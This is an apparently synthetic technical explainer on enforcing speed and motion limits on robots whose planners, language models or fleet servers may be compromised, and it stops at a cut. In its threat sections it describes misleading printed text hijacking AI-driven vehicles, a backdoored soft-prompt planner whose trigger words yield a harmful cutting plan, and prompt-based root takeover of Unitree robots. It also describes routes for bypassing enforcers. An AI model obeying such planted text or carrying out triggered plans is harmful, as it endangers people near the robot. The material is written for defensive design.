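# Runtime enforcement of speed and motion limits on autonomous robots when the command source may be compromised

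## How commands reach a robot's motors and how their source can be compromised

Runtime enforcement means checking a robot's commands while the robot is working, and changing or blocking those that would break a limit. On most mobile robots, the *command source*, which decides where the robot goes, is separate from the electronics that drive the wheels or legs. The source may be a route planner, a language model, a person with a joystick or a server that runs a whole fleet. Any of these can be hacked, given false information or wrong. A component between the source and the drive electronics can hold the robot to a top speed, or keep it out of an area, whatever the source commands.

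An *enforcer* sits between the command source and the motors and can change, replace or block commands. Researchers also call it a shield, a safety filter or a command gate. A *monitor* only checks and reports, so it affects the robot's motion only if an enforcer acts on what it reports.

### From a request to the wheels

A warehouse worker might ask a robot cart to fetch a crate from aisle 12. Many robots handle such a request with ROS 2, a widely used open-source middleware in which separate programs exchange messages. A program publishes messages on a named channel, called a *topic*, and every program that subscribes to that topic receives them. For long jobs, a program can use an *action* to send a request to another program, which reports its progress and then whether the job succeeded. Nav2, the main navigation package for ROS 2, is a convenient example because its developers publish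 its default settings.

The request first becomes a *goal*, a requested destination or task. A person can set one by clicking on a map, a language model can derive one from the worker's sentence, or a fleet server can assign one. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes two ways to run a fleet. In one, a central dispatcher tracks each robot's position, battery and current task, and the robot carries out one unit of work at a time. In the other, the robot makes most decisions itself. An attacker who compromises a central dispatcher can choose the next job for every robot it serves.

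Inside the robot, the goal goes to a planner, which computes a path from the current position across a *costmap*, a grid whose cells hold a cost for free, occupied or unknown space. By default, Nav2 calls the planner for a new path about once a second. Some operators set a longer interval, such as five seconds for the robot in *Nav2 (Autonomous Navigation)*.

The path doesn't specify speeds, so a second program, the path controller, uses the path and a smaller, more current map of nearby obstacles to compute how the robot should move right now. It outputs a *velocity command*, which consists of a forward speed v and a turning rate ω and is usually published on a topic named /cmd_vel. The default rate in Nav2's *Controller Server* is 20 commands a second, so a cart moving at 1 metre per second rolls 5 centimetres between commands. The controller also publishes a zero velocity when a goal ends,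 so an ordinary stop depends on the same software that set the robot moving.

On many robots the velocity command then passes through a smoother, which evens out abrupt changes, and perhaps a collision monitor, before it arrives at the base driver. The base driver turns the two numbers into wheel speeds. For a cart with two driven wheels a distance d apart, the arithmetic is:

left wheel speed = v − ωd/2

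right wheel speed = v + ωd/2

If v is 0.8 metres per second, ω is 0.4 radians per second and the wheels are half a metre apart, the left wheel should run at 0.7 metres per second and the right at 0.9. The motor drives hold those speeds with their own control loop, which commonly runs hundreds of times a second or faster. On a legged robot, a locomotion controller replaces the base driver and turns much the same command into joint movements.

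Robots built around large AI models keep most of this chain. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such robots, splits the chain into perception, planning, a policy that picks the next action, motion control and execution. Language models usually do the planning. Vision-language-action models, which map camera images and instructions to actions, combine planning and policy, and a robot that runs on one may never produce an explicit goal for anyone to check.

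### Where an enforcer can sit

There are four natural places on this path.

| Position | What passes there | Typical rate | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the planner | Goals and tasks | Once per task | Refuse the goal or ask a person |
| In the maps that the planner and controller use | Paths | About once a second | Close off areas, lower the speed in marked zones |
| Between the controller and the base driver | v and ω | About 20 times a second | Clamp the speed, correct the command, switch to braking |
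| In the base driver or motor drives | Wheel speeds, motor currents | Hundreds of times a second or more | Cap wheel speed or torque, cut the power |

To *clamp* a value is to set it to the limit if it is beyond the limit. Under a limit of 1 metre per second, a request for 3 metres per second becomes a request for 1.

An enforcer closer to the wheels is harder to get around but has less information about the purpose of a movement. A check on goals can distinguish a loading bay from a stairwell, but it can't stop a program that publishes velocity commands directly. Any route to the motors that avoids the enforcer is a *bypass*. *Nav2 deep dive* lists Nav2's collision monitor as independent safety, but the monitor can block only the velocity commands that pass through it.

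Nav2 lets an operator mark keep-out zones and speed zones on a map. The robot's own planner and controller apply these zones, so they hold against a bad goal from a hacked fleet server, but they give very little protection if the planner itself may be compromised. The designer therefore has to decide where the command source ends and where the *trusted part* begins, meaning the hardware, software, sensors and settings that must be intact for the enforcer's guarantee to hold. For a simple speed clamp on the robot's main computer, the trusted part includes that computer and its operating system, the file that stores the limit, the base driver and the connection between them. This arrangement is appealing because the trusted part doesn't include the planner.

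### Four levels of access

What an enforcer is worth depends on what the attacker can touch. Four levels of access cover most cases: source, network, host and sensor.

An attacker with *source access* can propose any goal or velocity command that the real source could send, in any order and at any time, including long runs of commands that each look harmless alone. The attacker cannot edit the enforcer, forge its sensor readings or reach the motors by another route. General-purpose language models now command robots directly, so text can deceive the source without anyone hacking it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes printed words that redirect AI-driven vehicles and drones.

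A hidden backdoor gives an attacker the same access but takes more preparation. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) studies household robots that send requests to a language model on a central server. Each robot adds a *soft prompt*, a small block of learned numbers that adapts the general model to the robot's job. The attacker either supplies the soft prompt's training data or has access to the facility that trains it, but has no access to the robot's hardware or the central model. The compromised training plants one or more secret trigger words, and when a trigger appears in a request, the model returns a harmful plan.

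Without a trigger in the request, the tampered planner was nearly indistinguishable from a clean one. Across seven language models, it handled 99.4% to 100% of ordinary requests correctly, and in a household simulator it completed about as many tasks as a clean planner. It would have passed an acceptance test on everyday jobs. When the request contained a trigger, the planner produced the complete harmful sequence in 97.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the trigger word. With twenty triggers planted at once, even the least reliable one worked 98.1% of the time.

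In a staged demonstration, the group then ran the planner on a physical robot, an arm on a wheeled base, and asked it to serve an apple. With the trigger in the request, the plan went from the apple to a toy knife and ended with a cut to a toy hand. The percentages count written plans and do not measure how often a robot would carry one out, and the models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Someone also has to get the trigger word into the request. But every step was an action the robot could ordinarily take, and a speed limit would have slowed the cut without preventing it. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported on the work in October after the team presented it at the robotics conference IROS, together with a defence, *PROTEA* (2026), in which another language model judges each planned action.

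*Network access* means that the attacker can send messages inside the robot. If the base driver accepts velocity commands from any program on the network, the attacker can bypass the enforcer by sending commands directly to the driver. The attacker can also flood or imitate other programs, but cannot change the code on the robot's computers unless a program there runs code it receives. For example, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509*, several firmware versions of Unitree's Go2 robot dog accepted a certain internal message from anyone on the same network without authentication. An attacker could use this to run their own code with full administrator rights once someone pressed a button on the hand controller.

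A more direct case is the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory that Spain's national cybersecurity institute published on 27 July, covers three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's app:

- Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could, with no login, watch its cameras, steer it, manage its positioning and lidar sensors, and issue the pause, stop and emergency-stop commands.
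- An attacker with a modified app could join a session that the real operator had open, see the video and partly interact with the robot without the operator noticing.
- An attacker on the local network could cut the operator off, open an unauthorised connection and keep the operator from regaining control.

INCIBE rated all three flaws as high severity and reported no fix. They are separate from the three flaws, one of them critical, in INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025). The July 2026 advisory has no information on whether movement commands sent this way still pass through speed limits in the robot's firmware, which is what matters for an enforcer. The first flaw also shows that real cases are untidy, because an attacker who can manage the lidar already has part of what sensor access provides, and one who can issue an emergency stop can halt the robot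 somewhere dangerous.

*Host access* is control of the computer that runs the enforcer. An attacker with this access can switch off a software enforcer, raise its limits or send commands directly to the motors. Only protections on separate hardware still work, such as limits in the motor drives or a physical emergency-stop circuit that cuts the power.

The security researcher Olivier Laflamme reached this level on Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid by two routes, described in *UniBLEed* (27 August 2026). The first, covered by CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*, starts from the same network as the robot and needs no login. The second starts from Bluetooth range and needs no pairing. Laskov (2026) pointed out in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both require the attacker to be nearby. Both give the attacker unrestricted control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, so the attacker could also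 edit a speed cap set in software on that computer.

Sources differ on what an attacker needs to use the Bluetooth route. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) says the attacker needs neither pairing nor credentials. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the demonstrated attack also used the target robot's secret key, which Unitree's cloud service would give to any account holder without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July, before the write-up came out, so the original demonstration no longer works. An attacker now needs an account tied to the robot, or the key itself.

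Laflamme also warned that one infected G1 could infect another, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. On 1 September, Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, but Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) noted that Laflamme had not checked the fix himself. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes an earlier Bluetooth takeover, from September 2025, that affected two of the company's robot dogs and two of its humanoids.

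*Sensor access* is the ability to falsify what the enforcer measures. An attacker who has it can make an obstacle seem farther away than it is, or the robot seem slower, without changing the commands or the code. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid security and found that attacks on lidar, the laser scanner that many robots use to measure distance, had progressed from crude interference to producing arbitrary false distances. Cross-checking several sensors helps, but researchers have mostly tested such defences against one attack at a time, and a coordinated attack on several sensors might overwhelm them. False distances can loosen a speed cap that rises when the way ahead is clear, but not a fixed cap on commanded speed, which uses no distance measurement.

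An attacker who starts with only influence over the command source can sometimes gain control of the host computer too. In a talk on the December 2025 programme of the CCC, a German hackers' association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described gaining administrator control of the computer inside Unitree robots by feeding deceptive instructions to the robots' AI agent. An enforcer on that computer would have faced a source-level attacker who became a host-level attacker. A designer who plans only for source-level access therefore also assumes that the source can't be used to take over the computer it runs on.

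### How common the flaws are

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community launched an open database of published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and CTFtime lists VicOne researchers as the organisers of the community's hacking events. The database's first analysis used data up to 16 November. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, such as by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

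That total includes much software that never moves anything, and only 255 of the records are specific to robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other 128 may have unconfirmed fixes, so the true share may be higher. Still, robot owners can't count on a patch, which is a fair argument for limits that hold while a flaw remains.

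The group judged that 81 of the robot records (31.8%) could have serious effects on physical safety. The records cover published flaws, and a count of flaws is a poor guide to how often people attack robots. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public attack on a humanoid, and the Unitree, Ghost Robotics and IROS cases all came from researchers.

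## What an enforcer can guarantee against any command source

The theory of runtime enforcement, which began in computer security, describes which limits an enforcer can guarantee no matter what commands a hijacked planner sends. It treats the command source as a black box, so the enforcer can observe the actions the source attempts but not the reasons for them.

### What halting can enforce

The simplest enforcer watches a program and terminates it just before a forbidden step. Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that such an enforcer can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property rules out some bad event, and every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A speed limit of 1 metre per second qualifies, because a robot that has reached 1.3 metres per second has broken the limit whatever it does afterwards.

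"The robot eventually returns to its charger" is a *liveness property*. However long the robot has wandered, it could still turn back, so there is never a point when the enforcer should step in. A halting enforcer can keep a hijacked robot from speeding, but it can't make the robot complete its tasks.

Schneider described these enforcers as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states and a rule that gives the next state, if any, for each state and attempted step. If there is no next state, the enforcer terminates the program. In his example, a program may send messages until it reads a file. If it tries to send one after that, the automaton has no next state, so the enforcer terminates the program.

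Some safety properties still can't be enforced by terminating the program. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but terminating the program doesn't prevent it, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, it becomes enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps. Many robot rules are about real time. For example, if the motors must get a fresh command every 100 milliseconds, an enforcer would break that rule by halting the software.

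### Correcting commands instead

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied enforcers, which they call *edit automata*, that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. A speed clamp is a simple example that suppresses an excessive speed request and inserts one at the limit.

An enforcer is judged by two standards. It is *sound* if every command sequence it outputs obeys the property being enforced. It is *transparent* if a sequence that already obeys the property comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent. Either standard is trivial to meet alone, since an enforcer that always outputs zero speed is sound under any speed limit, and one that passes every command through unchanged is transparent.

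Edit automata can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. They hold actions back while the program continues as if the actions had happened, then release them once they form an acceptable sequence, much as a database handles a transaction. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for actions whose effect depends on when they happen. That includes nearly everything a robot does, since a steering command delayed by two seconds steers the robot somewhere else. For robots, the useful part of the theory is that an edit automaton can also replace a command immediately.

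The same paper identifies only one computable safety property that no such enforcer can soundly enforce, the one that forbids everything, including doing nothing. This exception matters in practice because a moving robot can easily get into a position where every available command breaks a safety rule.

### Why robots are harder

A base driver expects a command in every cycle. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, adapted the theory to systems of this sort. Their enforcer may not halt the system, delay an event or drop one. It must emit exactly one output per cycle, in that same cycle, and it can't take back what it has already released. Their soundness condition is short:

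for every σ in Σ*, E(σ) satisfies φ

Here φ is the property, σ is a sequence of events, Σ* is the set of all finite sequences and E(σ) is what the enforcer lets through.

When several replacements would satisfy the property, their algorithm picks one at random. This is sound, but it could be alarming on a robot. If the limit is 1 metre per second in either direction, the algorithm could replace a command to go forwards at 3 metres per second with one to go backwards at 1 metre per second. Transparency doesn't prevent this, because it only concerns commands that were already acceptable. A designer needs a further rule, such as choosing the nearest permitted command, which is the idea behind the barrier functions described later.

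Halting the software doesn't immediately stop the robot, because braking takes time and distance. The enforcer therefore has to act while braking can still keep the robot within its limits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the general point that runtime protection must respond before intervention becomes infeasible. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test. A property is enforceable only if, from every acceptable state, at least one action leads to another acceptable state. The *safe set* is the set of states from which the enforcer can keep the robot within its limits whatever the source commands next.

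Many robots can always brake, and the Simplex design builds on this by keeping a trusted backup controller ready. But *Safe-ROS* (2025), which adds a verified safety layer to ROS robots, warns that stopping isn't always safe, for example in a hazardous place. A robot that halts on a forklift route may obey its speed limit while blocking the forklifts. If the rules forbid stopping there, the enforcer has to keep the robot from entering the route unless it can also get out.

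### A small enforcer worked by hand

The rule "no motion while the emergency stop is latched; speed at most 1 m/s otherwise" needs an automaton with only two states, *released* and *latched*. Pressing the emergency stop button moves the automaton to latched, and resetting the button with a key moves it back to released. Both signals come over their own wire, and no message from the command source counts as either.

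In each cycle the enforcer reads the wire first, then the command (v, ω), and then produces one output:

- In the released state, it clamps v to between −1 and 1 and passes ω unchanged.
- In the latched state, it outputs (0, 0).
- If the command is missing or either value is not a finite number, it outputs (0, 0).

A hostile source might send the following.

| Cycle | Button or key | Command (v, ω) | State | Output |
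|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | (0.8, 0) | Released | (0.8, 0) |
| 2 | – | (3, 0) | Released | (1, 0) |
| 3 | – | (−5, 0) | Released | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | – | (not a number, 0) | Released | (0, 0) |
| 5 | Button pressed | (1, 0) | Latched | (0, 0) |
| 6 | – | (0, 2), spin on the spot | Latched | (0, 0) |
| 7 | – | (1, 0), with a message that the stop is cleared | Latched | (0, 0) |
| 8 | Key turned | (0.5, 0) | Released | (0.5, 0) |

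Cycles 3, 4 and 6 are included because careless code often fails on them. A check that only tests whether v is greater than 1 accepts both −5 and "not a number", the latter because any greater-than comparison with that value is false. An enforcer that only zeroes the forward speed leaves a latched robot free to spin.

The enforcer is sound because every output obeys the rule, however long the sequence. In the released state the output speed is between −1 and 1 for any v, and in the latched state the output is zero. The enforcer is also transparent because in the released state it passes any valid command within the limit unchanged, and in the latched state it outputs (0, 0), which is the only compliant command.

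The exercise also exposes faults in the rule. Between cycles 2 and 3, the command goes from full speed forwards to full speed backwards, which the rule permits because it doesn't limit acceleration. In cycle 8, the robot drives off in the same cycle that someone turns the key. To make it wait for a separate start signal, a designer has to add a third state.

A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only commanded speed. If "no motion" means actual motion, no enforcer can satisfy the rule, because someone may press the button while the cart is rolling. A cart moving at 1 metre per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, takes half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. An enforceable version of the rule would require a zero command at once and a standstill within half a second, and the standstill would depend on the brakes.

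### What happens between commands

Distance and speed keep changing between commands. Su (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against STL*, argues that properties checked only at separate instants are therefore unsuitable for machines that interact with the physical world. Sarwar and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, write the specification as a *hybrid automaton*. Each state is a driving mode, with equations for how speed and distance change and a condition that must hold while the car is in that mode.

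Their example is a car with adaptive cruise control, which starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind a car doing a steady 50 km/h (about 13.9 metres per second). The gap must stay above 10 metres. A faulty controller orders acceleration at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, steady speed at 6 seconds and more acceleration at 9. Without an enforcer, the gap eventually drops below 10 metres. The specification allows the car to accelerate only when the gap is above 100 metres, and calls for it to slow down once the gap is below about 70. With the enforcer in place, the run goes differently:

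- At 1 second the gap is 98.9 metres, so the enforcer delays the acceleration until 1.29 seconds, when the slower car has fallen 100 metres behind.
- At 5.22 seconds the gap shrinks to 100 metres again. No command is due, so the enforcer inserts one to hold the speed steady.
- At 9 seconds, with a gap of 79.2 metres, it suppresses the order to accelerate.
- At 10.67 seconds, with the gap at 70 metres, it inserts an order to slow down.

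When the run ends at 15 seconds, the gap is 55.6 metres and the car is within about 1 metre per second of the speed of the car in front.

Only the intervention at 5.22 seconds requires the enforcer to work in continuous time. The controller in this example issues one command a second, so an enforcer that worked only on those ticks would have waited until 6 seconds, when the gap would have been about 5 metres smaller. At 20 commands a second, the difference would be much smaller. Delaying a braking command could be unsafe, but the delay at 1 second is harmless because it postpones speeding up, and the car carries on as before in the meantime.

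The enforcer took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event on an ordinary laptop, which would fit into a 50-millisecond robot cycle. But this was a simulation in which the car in front never braked. The method also works only for kinds of hybrid automata whose reachable states can be computed, and Sarwar and colleagues leave more complicated nonlinear motion to future work.

### Why the guarantee covers an attacker

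Most of this theory was developed for faulty programs, but it also applies to malicious ones because of how the proof works. Here q is the current state, including the enforcer's own memory, and u is the proposed command.

1. For every q in the safe set and every u that could arrive, the enforcer's output is one of the commands permitted in q.
2. Every command permitted in q keeps the robot within its limits and takes it to another state in the safe set.
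3. The robot starts in the safe set.
4. By induction, it is still in the safe set after any sequence of commands u₁, u₂, …, uₙ.

These steps don't depend on why the source sent a command. The sequence might come from a software bug, a language model's mistake or an attacker with a copy of the enforcer's code. Step 4 covers every possible sequence, including long runs of commands that each look harmless and sequences from an attacker who watches each output before choosing the next command. This is a *worst-case guarantee*, meaning that it holds for every possible command, given the stated assumptions.

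In *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* (2020), Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu proved such a guarantee for industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves in fixed cycles. Their theorem covers any controller whose possible actions come from a known list, even if it is full of malware. In a water-treatment example, a pump may start only if the controller has just read a high level in the tank that feeds it. The enforcer suppresses actions that break the rules, and if the controller reaches the end of its cycle before completing the required actions, the enforcer completes the cycle with correct actions of its own. In a follow-up, *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu put the enforcers on separate chips and tested them against five pieces of malware, with a simulated plant.

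Lanotte and colleagues also needed a separate proof that the enforcer doesn't freeze the controller, because an enforcer that stops producing output never produces a wrong one and so still counts as sound. A freeze would be dangerous on a robot whose base driver holds the last speed it received.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers a Moon robot whose commands come from an AI model. It defines the planner as an arbitrary mapping from what the robot has established to a list of actions. It proves that, if measurements are correct, the robot never takes an irreversible action whose preconditions are false, whichever planner it runs. One such action is pulling a module out of a live power unit, which ruins the connector. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the robot took no hazardous actions, while a method that acts on unchecked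 assumptions took one in 7% of the trials. Since the theorem already implies that the robot would take none, the trials mainly test whether the software matches the mathematics.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the stated property. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot that is ordered to deliver a package to Room 101, but a malicious sign redirects it to Room 103. The robot gets there without a collision and within its speed limit, so a safety check would find no violation.

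### Why a statistical guarantee doesn't carry over

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, write that training, prompting and output filters for AI systems mostly reduce risk empirically and don't provide enforceable guarantees. A *statistical guarantee* holds at a stated rate for inputs similar to those used to calibrate it.

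If a learned filter misses 10 out of 10,000 recorded dangerous commands, its developers can estimate that it misses about 0.1% of dangerous commands drawn from the same distribution. But an attacker can look for one command that the filter misses and send it repeatedly, 72,000 times an hour at 20 commands a second. The miss rate during the attack can then be 100%, even though the 0.1% estimate remains correct for ordinary use. Similarly, the backdoored household planner described earlier had near-perfect results on ordinary requests, which didn't reveal how it behaved when a request contained a trigger.

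A probabilistic guarantee can hold under attack. Cryptographers, for example, bound the chance that *any* efficient attacker forges a digital signature. Chepuri and Srivastava, whose enforcer checks signed missions, keep that bound separate from errors in perception and localisation, which have to be measured.

A worst-case guarantee needs a bound on sensor error that holds everywhere the robot can go, because a compromised command source can choose the route. A robot's position estimate might be accurate to within 10 centimetres 99.9% of the time on its usual routes, but a hostile source can send the robot past glass walls or down featureless corridors, where the error may be far larger.

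### The assumptions that remain

Every worst-case guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and there are six to check. An attacker with access only to the command source can't break most of them directly, but can choose circumstances that make them more likely to fail.

- The enforcer has the correct state. On the Moon robot, neither the planner's claims nor the inventory record can change what the enforcer treats as established; only trusted starting data and measurements can. This shuts out a lying planner, but not falsified sensors, which a later section covers.
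- The physical model is correct. A stopping distance measured on dry concrete is too short for a wet ramp, and a hostile source can pick the ramp. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that a physics simulator can state where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. A proof that relies on a learned model therefore takes on the weakness of a statistical guarantee.
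- The actuators work. A zero command stops nothing if a motor drive has jammed or the brakes have worn out.
- The enforcer runs on time. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software framework for robots run by AI agents, has a command checker that rejects infinite values and excessive speeds, but its documentation says that such checks can't detect a stalled process or a lost connection. At 1 metre per second, a half-second stall means half a metre of travel with no enforcement.
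- There is no bypass. Schneider's version of this requirement is that the enforcer must receive every relevant action, and he warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. On a robot, the designer has to find every program, radio link and service port that can reach the motors.
- The settings are intact. The speed limit, the code and the automaton's current state must all be out of the source's reach. Lanotte and colleagues forbid any change to the enforcer while it runs, and give it no internet or USB connection.

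These conditions can still depend on the attacker's motive. Lanotte and colleagues assume that malware never makes a controller overrun its time limit, because an overrun shuts the controller down and they expect the attacker to avoid that. The assumption does not hold for an attacker who would accept a shutdown.

The enforcer must itself be secured, but Lanotte and colleagues argue that it has a much smaller job than the controller. It checks one property, while the controller runs the whole process, takes updates and communicates with the outside world. The argument is convincing as long as the enforcer stays small. Adding more enforcers doesn't necessarily help. *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure can compromise several safeguards at once. For example, two enforcers that read the same lidar will both be wrong if its readings are wrong.

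## Fixed limits on speed, acceleration and the age of commands

The simplest enforcer for a mobile robot compares each velocity command with a few fixed limits. It needs only a clock and a record of its last output, not a map or an obstacle sensor. It can keep the commanded speed and acceleration within bounds whatever the source sends, and stop the robot when commands cease.

### The order of the checks

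A typical limiter handles a velocity command in five steps:

1. Check the format, and throw away a command with a missing, non-numeric or infinite value.
2. Check the age. Throw away a command that is too old, and brake if no fresh one has arrived for a set time.
3. Bring v and ω within their permitted ranges.
4. Limit how far each value can move from the previous output, which caps acceleration.
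5. Publish the result to the base driver.

Steps 3 and 4 work best in this order. If the previous output and the newly limited command are both within the speed range, every value between them is too, so step 4 can't push the output over the cap.

The exception is when someone lowers the cap while the robot is moving. Suppose a robot is travelling at 0.5 metres per second when an operator lowers the cap to 0.2. If the limiter allows a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and publishes 20 times a second, each output can be at most 0.125 metres per second slower than the last. The next two outputs, 0.375 and 0.25, still exceed the new cap, and the third meets it. If the limiter instead applied the cap after the deceleration limit, the new cap would hold at once, but the output would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in a single step.

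Those figures are defaults of Nav2's velocity smoother, which also caps speed at 0.5 metres per second and turning at 2.5 radians per second. The documentation page *Velocity Smoother* describes the smoother as a way to reduce motor wear from jerky movement and doesn't mention security.

The earlier two-state enforcer let a source switch the cart from full speed forwards to full speed backwards in one cycle. With the smoother's default settings, going from 0.5 metres per second forwards to 0.5 backwards takes eight outputs, or 0.4 seconds. A hostile source can still alternate between the two extremes indefinitely, changing the output by 0.125 metres per second every cycle.

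A deceleration limit also lengthens ordinary stops. Under the default limit, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second stops in 0.2 seconds and travels 5 centimetres. If the owner lowers the limit to 0.5 metres per second squared to protect a fragile load, the robot takes 1 second to stop and travels 25 centimetres. An emergency stop therefore needs a route to the motors that skips step 4.

By default, the smoother uses its own last output as the robot's current speed, so it limits commanded acceleration. It can instead use odometry, the robot's estimate of its own motion. This accounts for motors that lag behind their commands, but the odometry must then be trusted too.

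Nav2's *velocity_smoother.cpp* ignores any command that contains an infinite value or "not a number", so the previous valid command stays in effect until the timeout, which is one second by default. A robot moving at the default speed cap would travel about half a metre in that time and then brake. In the usual three-axis setting, the smoother limits forward, sideways and turning speed but passes vertical, roll and pitch speeds through unchanged. A wheeled base doesn't use those values, but a drone that acts on them needs the six-axis setting.

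### Clamping each value or scaling both

A robot with forward speed v and turning rate ω drives along a circle of radius v/ω. Suppose the limits are 1.0 metre per second and 1.5 radians per second, and the source commands 3 metres per second and 3 radians per second. The commanded radius is 1.0 metre.

Clamping each component separately gives:

v = 1.0, ω = 1.5, radius = 1.0/1.5 = 0.67 m

Common scaling multiplies both values by the same factor s, the largest that satisfies both limits:

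s = min(1, 1.0/|v|, 1.5/|ω|) = min(1, 1/3, 1/2) = 1/3

v = 1.0, ω = 1.0, radius = 1.0 m

Over a quarter turn, the requested path ends 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the side. The clamped command turns too tightly and ends 0.67 metres ahead and 0.67 metres to the side, almost half a metre from the requested endpoint. The robot could then clip a shelf that the requested path would have cleared. The scaled command follows the requested path but takes longer.

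*MIRRAX* (Cheah, Groves and colleagues, 2022) applies scaling to a robot that folds to fit through 150-millimetre access ports at nuclear sites. Its wheel motors have fixed speed limits, but the body speed they allow depends on the robot's current shape, so a fixed cap on body speed wouldn't work. At each time step, the controller looks for the velocity closest to the requested one that points in the same direction and stays within the motor limits.

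Nav2's smoother clamps each speed separately. Its scaling option, which is off by default, applies only to the acceleration limits. An older smoother described on the ROS Wiki adjusts linear and angular velocity together, in proportion to whichever is more restricted.

Scaling also has a weakness, because one absurd value suppresses the other. A command for 1 metre per second and 150 radians per second, perhaps from a unit error, becomes 1 centimetre per second and 1.5 radians per second. The robot spins almost on the spot, whereas clamping would have kept it moving forwards.

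Both methods give the same guarantee against a compromised source. They pass every pair of values within the limits, so an attacker who wants the 0.67-metre turn can request it directly. Scaling mainly helps when an uncompromised planner makes a request that is too fast.

Separate limits on each part of a velocity command can let a robot move faster than intended. A robot that can move sideways, with a limit of 0.5 metres per second on each axis, can travel diagonally at 0.71 metres per second. Capping the length of the whole velocity vector prevents this. Turning also adds speed. On a cart whose wheels are half a metre apart, driving at 1.0 metre per second while turning at 1.5 radians per second moves the outer wheel at 1.375 metres per second, even when both commanded values are within their limits.

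### Clamping or rejecting

An enforcer can also reject an excessive command and return a reason. It then needs a rule for what the robot does next, because if the base driver holds the last speed, the robot keeps moving as before.

An attacker can learn the speed cap from how the robot handles commands that exceed it, though this does not weaken a worst-case guarantee. If the robot rejects those commands, an attacker who knows only that the cap is between 0 and 4 metres per second can find it to within 1 centimetre per second in nine tries, by halving the range each time. Clamping gives no such feedback, but an attacker who can see the odometry can work out the cap from the robot's top speed.

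The difference between silently clamping a command and rejecting it is greater when the source is an uncompromised language model that plans each step from the result of the last. A command to move at 3 metres per second for 2 seconds should take the robot 6 metres. If the speed is silently clamped to 1 metre per second, the robot travels only 2 metres, and unless the model checks the odometry, its next command will be based on the wrong position. A rejection that includes the limit lets the model correct its request, though this requires another call to the model. The rejection also leaves a record of the attempt, and repeated attempts may indicate that the source is faulty or compromised.

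A clamping enforcer can provide most of this by reporting the values it applied. The wheel controller described next can publish its limited velocity, but this option is off by default.

### The limiter closest to the wheels

Many ROS 2 robots connect to their motors through ros2_control, a framework whose controllers turn body velocities into wheel commands. Its *diff_drive_controller*, for carts with two driven wheels, can limit speed, acceleration and *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. All of these limits are unset, and therefore inactive, by default.

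| | Nav2 velocity smoother | ros2_control wheel controller |
|---|---|---|
| Default forward speed limit | 0.5 m/s | None |
| Default turning limit | 2.5 rad/s | None |
| Default forward acceleration limit | 2.5 m/s² | None |
| Jerk limit | Not offered | Optional, unset |
| Default command timeout | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |

A builder who keeps both sets of defaults therefore has a speed cap in the smoother but none in the wheel controller. A program that sends commands straight to the wheel controller bypasses the smoother, so only the motors' top speed limits the robot. Setting the same cap in both places is an easy fix.

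The wheel controller marks its wheel spacing and radius as read-only, but not its speed limits or timeout. Nav2's smoother accepts new limits while running and checks only that they have the right number of values and the right signs. A program that can write these parameters could set the speed cap arbitrarily high, so enforcing the cap depends on access control.

Even an intact speed cap depends on correct measurements of the robot. The wheel controller divides the requested speed by the wheel radius in its configuration file to set how fast the wheels turn. If the file lists a radius of 5 centimetres but the actual radius is 10, the robot travels at twice the commanded speed, and a cap of 1 metre per second allows 2 metres per second.

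### Commands that arrive late

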